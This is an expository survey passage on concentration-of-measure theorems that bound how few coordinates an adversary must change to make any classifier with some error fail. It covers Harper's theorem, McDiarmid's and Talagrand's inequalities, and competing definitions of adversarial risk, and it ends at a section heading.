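# Concentration-of-measure bounds on sparse (Hamming and L0) adversarial perturbations

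## Sparse perturbations and the question of whether they are inevitable

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as the digit shown in a scanned image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In a sparse adversarial example, only a few of the numbers that make up the input are altered, though each may change a great deal. Since 2018, several theorems have established limits on how well any classifier can resist such changes. They use concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional probability distributions, almost all of the probability lies close to any set that is not extremely small. One of these theorems applies to inputs with n independent parts. It shows that if a classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, an adversary can make it fail on almost all of them by changing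 a number of parts proportional to √n.

### What the adversary may change

A threat model specifies which changes an adversary may make. Under the L0 threat model, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) defines it for images, the adversary may change at most a fixed number of pixels and may set each of them to any value in the image's range. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, contrast this with the more usual attack, which alters every pixel but limits the total strength of the change. Changes to a few pixels are often easy to see. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, note that the altered pixels usually differ sharply in colour from their surroundings, and they compare such an attack to a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield.

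The size of a perturbation here is the Hamming distance between the original and perturbed inputs, which is the number of positions where they differ. Papers on images usually call this L0 distance. Changing a grey value from 0.50 to 0.51 adds one to the distance, and so does changing it from 0 to 1. The adversary's budget, b, is the largest number of positions the adversary may change.

The inputs within a budget of b form a set called an L0 ball, although it is not shaped like a ball. For an image of three pixels, the one-pixel changes lie on three perpendicular lines through the original point, and the two-pixel changes fill three planes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, stress that this set is not convex. If two images each differ from the original in one pixel, and the pixels are different, then their average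 differs from it in two pixels and exceeds a budget of one. Many standard tools for checking neural networks work with convex sets, so they do not apply directly. Trying every set of pixels also soon becomes impractical, since a 28×28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five.

Counts also depend on the unit. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, define a coordinate as the value of one colour channel at one location, and a pixel as all the channels at that location. Grey images have one channel, so a 28×28 handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 of each. A 32×32 colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 coordinates. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), like Croce and Hein, counts a colour pixel once however many of its channels change, so a budget of 10 pixels may alter 30 coordinates. A budget of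 10 coordinates can safely be read as a budget of 10 pixels, because 10 coordinates never lie in more than 10 pixels. The unit affects a bound that grows like √n, since for a CIFAR-10 image √n is 32 if n counts pixels and about 55 if it counts coordinates.

### What counts as failure

Suppose inputs are drawn at random from some distribution and every possible input has a true label. The error region of a classifier is the set of inputs it labels incorrectly. The initial error, ε, is the probability that a random unaltered input falls in that region. An adversary with budget b succeeds on an input if some point of the error region lies within distance b of it. The inputs on which the adversary succeeds form the b-expansion of the error region. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, call the probability of this expansion the adversarial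 risk.

This restatement removes the classifier's inner workings from the problem. The task is now to bound how much probability lies within b changes of a set of probability ε. A bound that holds for every such set holds for every classifier with error ε.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of failure by what they compare with the classifier's answer on the altered input. The error-region definition above uses the true label of the altered input. Other definitions use the classifier's answer on the original input, or the original input's true label. All three agree if the classifier was right on the original input and the alteration doesn't change the true label. Sparse changes of unlimited strength can violate the second condition. An adversary who can freely choose enough pixels can turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that then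 answers "8" is correct.

The minimal perturbation is the smallest number of coordinates that must be changed to make a given classifier fail on a given input. This number is rarely known exactly.

### Attacks, certificates and inevitability bounds

Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbation of some MNIST digit, for some network, changes 9 pixels. Nobody knows this number in advance, and researchers bound it from above and below.

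If an attack causes a misclassification by changing 12 pixels, the minimal adversarial perturbation for that classifier and input is at most 12 pixels. A better attack may lower this upper bound. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial perturbation exists within the limits it searched. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, an attack failed on 75–84% of images when tested on networks that had been trained using that same attack, while a random search failed on only 35–61%.

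A certificate is a proof that no change within some budget alters the classifier's answer on a given input. If the digit is certified at 6 pixels and the network classifies it correctly, the minimal perturbation is at least 7 pixels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain such proofs by building a classifier that removes pixels at random many times and takes the consensus of the answers. Deng and colleagues instead examine an ordinary network. Their procedure splits the possible pixel sets into groups, tries to prove each group safe, and passes the hardest remaining cases to an exact solver. If the solver is sound and complete, the procedure ends with either a proof or an adversarial example, which closes the gap between attacks and certificates at that budget. Many certification methods are less thorough and can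 fail to certify an image that is safe.

An inevitability bound is a perturbation budget within which an adversary can make any classifier fail on most inputs. For example, the bound might be 85 pixels for 99% of inputs. Like the result of an attack, this is an upper limit on how many pixels the adversary needs to change, but it follows from a theorem about the distribution of inputs and can be obtained without building or running a network. The bound does not identify which pixels to change, and the remaining 1% of inputs may not fail within that budget.

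So an attack that succeeds by changing 12 pixels is consistent with a bound of 85, but a robustness certificate could contradict it. If a classifier's answers were correct and certified against changes of up to 100 pixels on half of all inputs, a bound of 85 pixels for 99% of inputs could not hold for that classifier, and one of the theorem's premises would have to be false for that data.

### How the question arose

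Attacks that limit the number of changed features came before the theorems. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) ranked an input's features by their influence on a network's output and altered the most useful ones, up to a fixed number. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan then tested whether changing a single pixel could fool a network. On low-resolution images, strongly altering one random pixel often worked within a few trials, and on high-resolution images, altering about 50 random pixels often did. Those trials could push values outside the valid range, which the L0 threat model forbids, so they added a greedy search that chose pixels more carefully and needed only weaker changes. Su and colleagues searched over both position and colour with differential evolution, a method that repeatedly recombines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Changing one pixel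 fooled three networks on 23–35% of the CIFAR-10 images in their test.

Defences against adversarial examples of every kind kept failing soon after publication, and in 2018 several groups asked whether results like these were due to high-dimensional geometry itself rather than just flaws in the networks of the day.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the artificial task of telling whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. A search confined to the spheres still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They proved that if any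 model misclassifies a fixed fraction of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, their formula gives roughly 0.10.

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) used a model closer to real images, in which a smooth function produces each image from d independent Gaussian random numbers, much as some image generators do. If the function stretches distances by at most a factor of L and no class has more than half of the probability, a change of size 2L is enough to alter any classifier's answer on more than 80% of images. By comparison, a typical image has size about √d. They counted any change of answer as a failure, so their result applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes.

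In neither result was a perturbation measured by the number of coordinates it changes. Diochnos and colleagues used that measure for strings of n fair random bits. Mahloujifar and colleagues then showed that the sphere, the Gaussian and the bit string are all instances of concentration of measure, and that the same argument works wherever it holds. Around the same time, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave the question its usual wording in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* and proved a separate theorem for sparse changes.

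The bounds in these papers, of order 1/√n on the sphere and √n for b

 strings, are of the same order relative to the largest possible distance in each space. Two points on a unit sphere are at most 2 apart, while two strings of n bits can differ in all n places, so √n changed bits are a fraction 1/√n of the maximum.

### The square-root result and its two premises

In a product distribution, the coordinates are independent, though each may have its own distribution. The simplest example is a string of coin flips, where the coins may have different biases. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that, for every product distribution, if a classifier has a fixed nonzero initial error, however small, changing on the order of √n of an input's n coordinates is enough to move almost every input into the error region.

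The constants are moderate. For fair random bits and an initial error of 1%, Diochnos and colleagues found that fewer than 1.52√n changes bring the adversarial risk to one half, and fewer than 3.04√n bring it to 99%. With 784 coordinates, these are at most 42 and 85 changes. The inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use (proved in the next section) gives the same 3.04√n for any product distribution. Eighty-five coordinates are about 11% of a 784-coordinate input, which is not a subtle change, but the share shrinks as inputs grow. At a million coordinates, the bound is 3,040 changes, or 0.3%.

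The result requires the classifier to make some error, because a perfect classifier has no error region for inputs to be near. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe the sphere result as covering even an optimal classifier, but that theorem, by Gilmer and colleagues, also requires a non-zero error. Shafahi and colleagues replace this premise with the assumption that no class packs its probability too densely into a small part of the space. They count it as a failure when a change moves an input out of the region that the classifier assigns to its class.

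The other premise is that the probability is spread over many independent coordinates. Suppose 99% of all 784-coordinate images are entirely black and 1% are entirely white, and a classifier misclassifies an image exactly when more than half of its coordinates are white. Its initial error is 1%, but a black image needs 393 changes before it is misclassified, far more than 85. The theorem does not apply here because all coordinates in an image have the same value, so they are not independent.

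Photographs and handwritten digits lie somewhere between coin flips and this example, because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other. Diochnos and colleagues wrote that such bounds did not cover the distributions that generate images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region with a probability of 1% at an average straight-line distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with an error of 0.7% had mistakes at a distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone did not force its mistakes to be that close. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the sphere theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

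Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the strength of the adversary and how changes are measured. The newest evidence is mixed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied the same images at different resolutions, measuring changes by Euclidean distance. As resolution increased, each class occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space, which weakens the case for inevitability, but adversarial examples became easier to construct. They leave open how much of this comes from the geometry of the data and how much from the networks.

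## How sets grow under Hamming distance

Let S be any set of inputs with probability ε, such as a classifier's error region, and let S_b be its b-expansion, the set of inputs within b changes of S. The square-root result depends on how fast S_b grows with b, specifically how large b must be before S_b holds half of the probability, or 99% of it.

Expanding S by b and then expanding the result by c gives the same set as expanding S by b + c, because an adversary with b + c changes can make b of them first and c afterwards. A proof can therefore bound the growth in stages.

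Mahloujifar and colleagues measure how quickly sets grow in a given distribution by its concentration function, α(b). This is the largest probability that can remain outside a set after it is expanded by b changes, given that the set started with at least half of the probability. If α(b) is 0.01, at least 99% of inputs lie within b changes of any such set.

The definition covers only sets with probability at least one half, but it also implies a bound for smaller ones. Suppose S has probability greater than α(b) but S_b has probability at most one half. Then the inputs outside S_b have probability at least one half, so their b-expansion misses at most α(b) of the probability. Since S has probability greater than α(b), this expansion must contain a point of S. That point is within b changes of an input outside S_b, which is a contradiction because S_b contains every input within b changes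 of S. So b changes expand any set of probability above α(b) to more than one half, and another b changes leave at most α(b) outside.

### Fair bits and Harper's theorem

For n fair bits, all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely, so the probability of a set is its share of the strings. In 1966 Harper identified Hamming balls as the sets that grow most slowly. A Hamming ball consists of all strings within some distance of a centre. For example, the ball of radius 38 around the string of all zeros contains the strings with at most 38 ones. *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube* (2018) states that among all sets of a given size "the Hamming balls have minimal closed neighbourhoods", where a closed neighbourhood is a 1-expansion.

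Results of this kind are called isoperimetric inequalities, after the classical theorem that a round ball has the smallest surface of any body with its volume. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, restates the theorem as saying that, among bodies of a given volume, the ball has the least volume within distance t of it. Because this version doesn't mention surfaces, it also makes sense for strings of bits. *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* (2018) describes Harper's theorem as a discrete analogue of the corresponding inequality for Gaussian distributions, where the sets that grow slowest are half-spaces.

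Most set sizes don't match a ball exactly. For these sizes, the slowest-growing set is a ball plus part of the next layer, with the strings of that layer taken in a fixed order. *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (2018) uses this order to state that, for any number of changes b, no set of the same size has a smaller b-expansion.

Take n = 100. About 1% of all strings have at most 38 ones. Flipping b zeros to ones takes a string in this ball to one with at most 38 + b ones, so the b-expansion is simply a larger ball:

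| Flips allowed | Strings reached | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 38 ones | 1.0% |
| 3 | at most 41 ones | 4.4% |
| 6 | at most 44 ones | 13.6% |
| 9 | at most 47 ones | 30.9% |
| 12 | at most 50 ones | 54.0% |
| 15 | at most 53 ones | 75.8% |
| 18 | at most 56 ones | 90.3% |
| 21 | at most 59 ones | 97.2% |
| 24 | at most 62 ones | 99.4% |

A typical string has 50 ones, so it is 12 flips, or 1.2√n, from the ball. By Harper's theorem, any other set of the same size reaches at least as much probability in every row. The concentration function gives almost the same answer. For 100 fair bits, α(12) is about 0.008, so any set with probability above 0.8% expands to more than half of the total probability within 12 flips and more than 99% within 24.

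The square root comes from the spread of the number of ones. This number has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. A ball with 1% of the probability ends 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, a gap of about 1.16√n ones. With 10,000 bits, the gap is about 116 ones, so changing only about 1.2% of a typical point's coordinates moves it into the ball.

Diochnos and colleagues turn this into a formula for large n. A set of fair-bit strings needs at most about (z(q) − z(p))/2 × √n flips to grow from probability p to probability q. Here z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normal distribution has probability p. In the limit, growing from 1% to 50% takes fewer than 1.17√n flips, and growing from 1% to 99% takes fewer than 2.34√n. They also computed the sizes of the balls directly for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits and got nearly the same multiples of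 √n.

Very small sets grow faster in proportion to their size. In the example, the first flip multiplies the ball's probability by 1.7, while the thirteenth multiplies it by 1.14. *Proving the optimality of the product construction for the intersection–union problem* (2026) uses Harper's theorem to prove a lower bound on this growth. If a set of m-bit strings has a probability of at most e^(−L), i flips multiply its probability by at least (1 + √L/(2√m)) to the power i. This holds when m is large, L is within a certain range and i is not too big.

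### Sets that expand at once

Harper's theorem concerns the slowest case, and many sets grow much faster. Half of all strings have an even number of ones, and flipping any bit of any other string brings it into this set. Half of all strings also start with 1, and any other string can be brought into that set by flipping its first bit. By contrast, 54% of strings of length 100 have at most 50 ones, and allowing one flip expands that set to only 62% of strings.

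Small sets vary just as widely. The strings that begin with seven ones have a probability of 1/128, or 0.8%. Any string, whatever its length, can be moved into this set with at most seven flips, and half of all strings need at most three. A randomly scattered set is closer still. If 1% of the 100-bit strings are picked at random, about 64% of all strings will be in the set or one flip away from it. Nearly every string will be within two flips of the set, because 5,051 strings lie within two flips of any given string and at least one of them will almost certainly have been picked.

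A set grows slowly when its boundary is small. *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube* (Keevash and Long, 2018) proves that a set whose boundary is close to the smallest possible for its size must be close to a generalised Hamming ball. Sets that attain the minimum exactly are not always balls, but *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* shows that each one lies between two balls with the same centre and radii that differ by 2. Harper's theorem uses only a set's size to give a number of flips that is certain to be enough, so a set that doesn't resemble a ball may need far fewer.

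### From fair bits to any product distribution

Harper's argument counts strings, so it does not apply directly to biased bits or to grey values. McDiarmid's inequality, published in 1989, covers every product distribution. Zhao, in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, gives its content in plain words: a function of many independent variables is concentrated near its mean if no single variable can change it much. More exactly, let f be a function of n independent coordinates, and suppose that changing any one coordinate changes f by at most 1. If a is the mean of f, then

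P(f ≤ a − t) ≤ e^(−2t²/n),

and the same bound holds for P(f ≥ a + t).

To use this, let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to the nearest point of S. Changing one coordinate of x can move it at most one step closer to S or one step further away, so f meets the condition. It equals zero exactly when x is in S, which happens with probability ε. Mahloujifar and colleagues then set t equal to the mean, a, and get

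ε = P(f ≤ 0) ≤ e^(−2a²/n), so a ≤ √(n ln(1/ε)/2).

If inputs were typically far from S, a distance of zero would be a large deviation from the mean, which is rare by McDiarmid's inequality. Inputs fall in a set with a probability of 1% too often for that to be true, so the mean distance must be small. For ε = 0.01, ln(1/ε) is 4.61, and the mean distance is at most 1.52√n. With 100 coordinates, this bound is 15.2 changes, and the mean distance to the ball of strings with at most 38 ones is 12.0.

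A bound on the mean still allows some inputs to be much further away. Applying the inequality in the upward direction deals with them. All but a fraction δ of inputs have a distance of at most

b = √(n ln(1/ε)/2) + √(n ln(1/δ)/2).

The first term covers the distance from S to a typical input, and the second covers the distance from a typical input to inputs unusually far from S. When ε and δ are both 0.01, the terms are equal and b is 3.04√n.

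### Talagrand's form and the constants

Talagrand proved a shorter inequality of the same kind. For any set S in a product space,

probability of S_b ≥ 1 − e^(−b²/n)/μ(S),

where μ(S) is the probability of S. This is the version that Mahloujifar and colleagues quote. To leave at most δ outside, it is enough to take b = √(n(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))).

The shorter form is never better than the two-term bound from McDiarmid's inequality, and the two are equal exactly when ε = δ. Talagrand also proved a sharper version and observed that it matches the best bound then known from McDiarmid's method. The table compares the results, with the multiples of √n rounded up.

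| Bound | Inputs | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harper's theorem, in the limit of large n | fair bits | 1.17√n | 2.34√n |
| Formula of Diochnos and colleagues, for every n | fair bits | 1.52√n | 3.04√n |
| McDiarmid's inequality, applied twice | any product distribution | 2.11√n | 3.04√n |
| Talagrand's shorter form | any product distribution | 2.31√n | 3.04√n |

Covering every product distribution therefore loosens the bound only a little. The general bound for reaching 99% is 30% higher than the limiting value for fair bits. The gap is wider for reaching one half, where the first row gives a bound of at most 33 changes for a 784-coordinate input and the last row gives at most 65.

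Part of this gap may come from the proofs, since sets may grow slowest for fair bits. Talagrand asked whether sets with at least half of the probability always obey a bound that shrinks as fast as the one for fair bits, up to a constant factor. He reduced the question to bits with unequal biases and remarked that fair bits are intuitively the worst case, but he did not prove it.

Talagrand's results for biased bits fit the intuition that coordinates that rarely vary contribute less to the distance between sets. If every bit is 1 with probability p, the number of ones has a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)), which is largest at p = 1/2. For fixed p and large n, Talagrand's bound shrinks in proportion to this standard deviation as p moves away from 1/2. At p = 0.1, growing a set from 1% to 99% probability takes at most about 1.82√n changes, compared with 3.04√n for fair bits.

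### Why the range of values and the size of a change don't matter

The bounds above don't depend on how many values each coordinate can take. They are the same for grey images, whose pixels often have 256 possible values, as for bit strings with the same number of coordinates. Talagrand's proof, which uses induction to add one coordinate at a time, shows why.

Suppose the inequality holds for n coordinates, and let S be a set of inputs with n + 1 coordinates. Let B be the set of beginnings of members of S, meaning their first n coordinates. For each possible last value v, let S(v) be the set of beginnings that occur in S together with v. Take a random input with beginning x and last value v. To reach S, the adversary can either keep v and move x into S(v), or move x into the larger set B and make one more change, replacing v with a value that completes a member of S. The induction step bounds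 the number of changes along each route, takes the smaller of the two bounds for each v, and averages over v.

That extra change adds 1 to the Hamming distance whether the last coordinate has two possible values or a million, and whether the new value is near the old one or far from it. The remaining inequality involves only a single coordinate, and its worst case is a coordinate that behaves like a fair coin. Half of the probability goes to values for which S(v) is as large as B, and the other half to values for which it is smaller by a fixed factor. Allowing more values can't produce a worse case.

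Suppose an image has 100 grey values, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each value is equally likely to be above or below 0.5, so this is the fair-bit example again. The set S of images with at most 38 values above 0.5 has a probability of 1%, and a typical image is 12 changes away from S.

However, those changes may need to be large. A value of 0.9 has to fall by at least 0.4 to stop counting. If the adversary could change every value, but only by up to 0.1, then only values between 0.5 and 0.6 could stop counting. A typical image has about 10 of these, which is too few. The bounds therefore depend on the adversary being free to set a changed coordinate to any value. Talagrand also treats distances that give some coordinates more weight than others. If coordinate i has weight aᵢ, the sum of the squared weights replaces n in the bound.

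A coordinate can be a compound object. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same inequality to attacks on training data, where each coordinate is a labelled example and one change replaces the whole example. A colour pixel can also count as one coordinate with a three-part value. If the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10-sized image were independent, changing about 97 of them would be enough to expand a set from probability 1% to 99%, however strongly the three channels within each pixel depended on one another. Treating all 3,072 channel values as separate coordinates requires the channels to be independent too, and gives a weaker bound of about 168 changed values, which could lie in 168 different pixels.

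### Origins in coding theory and geometry

In *Bounds on Conditional Probabilities with Applications in Multi-User Communication*, Ahlswede, Gács and Körner (1976) studied whether a code can carry more information if its users tolerate frequent errors. A decoder assigns a set of received strings of length n to each message. Suppose the correct set contains the received string only a tenth of the time. They expanded the set to include every string within a certain number of changes, where that number grows faster than √n but more slowly than n. The expanded set contains the received string almost always, yet it is not much larger on the exponential scale that determines a code's rate. For the problems they studied, it followed that tolerating frequent errors does not increase the achievable rate in the limit of large n.

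This step became known as the blowing-up lemma. Ahlswede and colleagues proved it by applying Margulis's lower bound on the boundary of a set again after each change. On the standard-deviation scale used above for fair bits, each change moves the set forward by at least a constant divided by √n. Their constant depends on the symbol probabilities, so the bound can be weak when some symbols are rare. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) calls the original proof rather technical and credits Marton with a later, purely information-theoretic proof. The modern lemma has no such constant and, as *Second-Order Converses via Reverse Hypercontractivity* (2018) points out, works for any alphabet. *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (2018) derives it in a few lines from McDiarmid's inequality.

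The other line of work came from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. According to *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024), Vitali Milman popularised concentration of measure in the 1970s as a phenomenon to study in its own right. Mahloujifar and colleagues trace the inequality for product spaces to Amir and Milman in 1980 and to a 1986 book by Milman and Schechtman. Talagrand notes that the book proves only special cases, but that its argument extends word for word to the general case. He also says that his own induction proves nothing about ordinary Hamming distance that the older method could not. He included this case because it was the simplest introduction to his technique, which achieves more in other settings.

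*A strong converse for stabilizer codes over Pauli channels* (Tomamichel, 2026) applies the blowing-up lemma to a class of quantum error-correcting codes. Anthropic's Claude found and wrote the proof under Tomamichel's guidance. The error patterns that such a code can correct form a set in a product space. If that set's probability is not exponentially small, changing a small fraction of the positions turns almost every error pattern into a correctable one.

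### Where independence enters

The usual proof of McDiarmid's inequality reveals the coordinates of a random input one at a time and updates the expected distance to S after each one. This estimate starts at the mean and ends at the true distance. If the coordinates are independent, learning one does not change the distribution of the later ones. Any two values of that coordinate can then be compared while the later coordinates are held fixed, and the resulting distances differ by at most 1, so each coordinate can move the estimate only within a range of width 1. Upward and downward steps largely cancel, which leaves a total deviation of order √n.

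The bound for independent coordinates can fail when coordinates are dependent, as they are in the previous section's example of all-black and all-white images. In that example, 99% of images are black, and S consists of images in which more than half of the 784 coordinates are white. Before any coordinate is revealed, the expected distance to S is 389. The first coordinate reveals the whole image, so the estimate rises to 393 if it is black and drops to 0 if it is white. These two estimates differ by 393, whereas with independent coordinates they would differ by at most 1. The bound for independent coordinates would have put the mean distance at 43 or less.

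Marton (1996), in *Bounding d-Distance by Informational Divergence*, uses independence differently and gives another explanation of the square root. Suppose x is drawn from the product distribution and y from the same distribution restricted to S. Restricting a distribution to an event of probability ε shifts it by ln(1/ε) units of information, or 4.61 units when ε is 1%. Spread over all n coordinates, this shift averages 4.61/n per coordinate. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions that differ by D units can be sampled together so that the results disagree with probability at most √(D/2). For the average coordinate this is 1.52/√n, so the expected number of disagreements over n coordinates is at most 1.52√n. Since y is in S, the mean distance from x to S is also at most 1.52√n, the same bound that McDiarmid's inequality gave.

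Independence matters here because it keeps a disagreement in one coordinate from affecting the next. Marton also studied Markov chains, in which each coordinate depends on the one before it. A disagreement can then persist for several coordinates, and the bound grows by a factor that depends on how long earlier coordinates continue to influence later ones.

Suppose each bit copies the previous one with probability 0.95 and flips it otherwise. The distributions of the next bit after a 0 and after a 1 then differ by 0.9, so Marton's factor is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The bound on the mean distance to a set of probability 1% rises from 1.52√n to 15.2√n. With 784 coordinates that is 425 changes, which is useless as a bound because two independently drawn strings from this chain differ in only 392 positions on average. With a million coordinates it is about 15,200 changes, or 1.5% of the input.

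Independent coordinates guarantee that sets grow at the square-root rate, but some distributions with dependent coordinates are concentrated as well. Mahloujifar and colleagues list random orderings of n items among the distributions whose sets grow at this rate. The coordinates of a random ordering are dependent because no item can appear twice.

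## Why a classifier with some error fails on nearby inputs

The results on growing sets apply to classifiers when S is the error region. Whether reaching that region counts as a successful attack depends on which label is correct for the altered input, and researchers define the correct label in different ways.

### Three definitions of failure

Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer on x and c(x) the true label. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in use by what they compare with h(x′):

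| Definition | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) differs from c(x′), the true label of the altered input |
| Prediction change | h(x′) differs from h(x), the answer on the original input |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) differs from c(x), the true label of the original input |

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call the error-region definition "exact in the ball", because it requires a robust classifier to match the true labels everywhere within the budget. They call the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball", because it requires a robust classifier to give the same label to every input within the budget.

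The choice of definition depends partly on which labels are available. The prediction-change definition needs none. The corrupted-instance definition needs the label of the original input, which any labelled test set supplies. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes this definition as the most widely used. The error-region definition also needs the true label of every altered input, and for images a person usually has to provide it.

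All three definitions agree when the classifier was right about the original input and the change does not alter the true label. If the true label stays the same, the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree even if the classifier was wrong about the original input. Whether the label plausibly stays the same depends on the data. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* contrasts CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs are well separated, with MNIST, where a 3 easily becomes an 8 and some digits could be either a 1 or a 7.

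### Conjunctions as a test case

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a very simple kind of rule, the monotone conjunction. It picks out some of the input's bits and gives the label "yes" if all of them are 1, and "no" otherwise. Both the true rule and the classifier are conjunctions, but they may pick out different bits. For inputs of 100 fair random bits, counting zeros gives the average number of flips that an attack needs:

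| True rule | Classifier | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | the same 10 bits | infinite | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 bits | all 100 bits | 10.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 20 bits | 8 of those 20 bits | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The classifier that uses the same 10 bits as the true rule makes no errors, so its error region is empty. No attack can succeed under the error-region definition, and the classifier's robustness is infinite. Under the other two definitions, it fails after five flips on average, because a typical input has five zeros among the ten bits and flipping them turns a correct "no" into a correct "yes".

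The 100-bit classifier answers "yes" only if every bit is 1, and it is wrong on about one input in a million. A typical input has ten zeros among the 20 bits that determine the true label. After the adversary flips those ten, the true label is "yes", but the classifier still answers "no" because other bits are still 0. The adversary would have to flip about 50 bits to make the classifier answer "yes". The error-region definition therefore makes this classifier look five times as fragile as the other two definitions do.

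Ordinary learning can produce such classifiers. Diochnos and colleagues tested the FIND-S algorithm on 7,232 random training examples. FIND-S starts with the conjunction of all 100 bits and drops any bit that is 0 in a "yes" example. When the true rule had 20 or more bits, "yes" examples were so rare that the training set almost never contained one, and the algorithm kept all 100 bits. Averaged over 500 runs for each size of rule, the error-region distance was about half the number of bits in the true rule, while the other two distances stayed near 50. When the true rule had one to eight bits, FIND-S found it exactly, so the error-region distance was infinite.

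The definitions almost agree for the 8-bit classifier, which is wrong on about 0.4% of inputs. Setting the classifier's eight bits to 1 takes four flips on average and usually leaves the true label at "no", because some of the other 12 bits are still 0. Diochnos and colleagues observed the same agreement with a second algorithm, which used at most eight bits at the accuracy they required.

The square-root bound limits the distance to an error, which can be shorter than the distance to a change in the classifier's prediction. For the 100-bit classifier with an error of one in a million, McDiarmid's inequality puts the average distance to the error region at 26.3 flips or less, and the actual distance is 10. Changing the prediction takes 50 flips, which doesn't contradict the bound.

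### What a perfect classifier must get right

An infinitely robust classifier must be right even on inputs that never occur naturally, so making no mistakes on the data is not enough. Gourdeau and colleagues consider inputs whose first two bits are always equal. Suppose the true label is the first bit and the classifier outputs the second. The classifier is right on every input that can occur, so its initial error is zero and the square-root bound does not cover it. But if an adversary flips the first bit of any such input, the true label changes, the classifier's output doesn't, and the classifier is wrong.

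The corrupted-instance definition has the opposite problem, since it can penalise a classifier that is right everywhere. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the true label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so under this definition a single flip makes the true rule itself fail on every input.

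A classifier that ignores its input can even have a lower corrupted-instance risk than the true rule. On the parity problem with fair bits, a classifier that always answers "no" has a risk of only one half. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* proves a similar result for conjunctions. If the true rule is a conjunction of three bits and the adversary may flip one, the true rule fails on half of all inputs, while the constant "no" fails on only one eighth. As the budget approaches n, the classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk becomes a constant. Under the error-region definition, by contrast, the best classifier can have an adversarial risk of zero, as *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also points out.

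For these reasons, both Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for theoretical work.

### The theorem for fair bits

For fair bits, Harper's theorem applies directly to the error region. Diochnos and colleagues start with a Hamming ball whose probability equals the initial error. They prove, one flip at a time, that b flips raise the adversarial risk to at least the probability of the ball with the same center and a radius larger by b.

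This theorem gives the fair-bit constants in the previous section. Starting from an error of 1%, 1.17√n flips are enough to reach 50% and 2.34√n to reach 99% as n grows. The constants that hold for every n are larger, 1.52√n and 3.04√n, because Diochnos and colleagues estimate the size of a ball differently in the two cases. For large n, they use the central limit theorem, which is nearly exact. To cover every n, they use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how often a sum of independent terms strays far from its mean. This estimate is looser. For a ball with a probability of 1%, it shows only that the probability is below about 6.7%.

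They also bound the number of flips needed to make the classifier fail, averaged over all inputs. With an initial error of 1%, this average is less than 1.17√n for large n and less than 1.53√n for every n. Some inputs need many more flips, but inputs close to the error region need fewer, which lowers the average.

### Two expansions for any concentrated distribution

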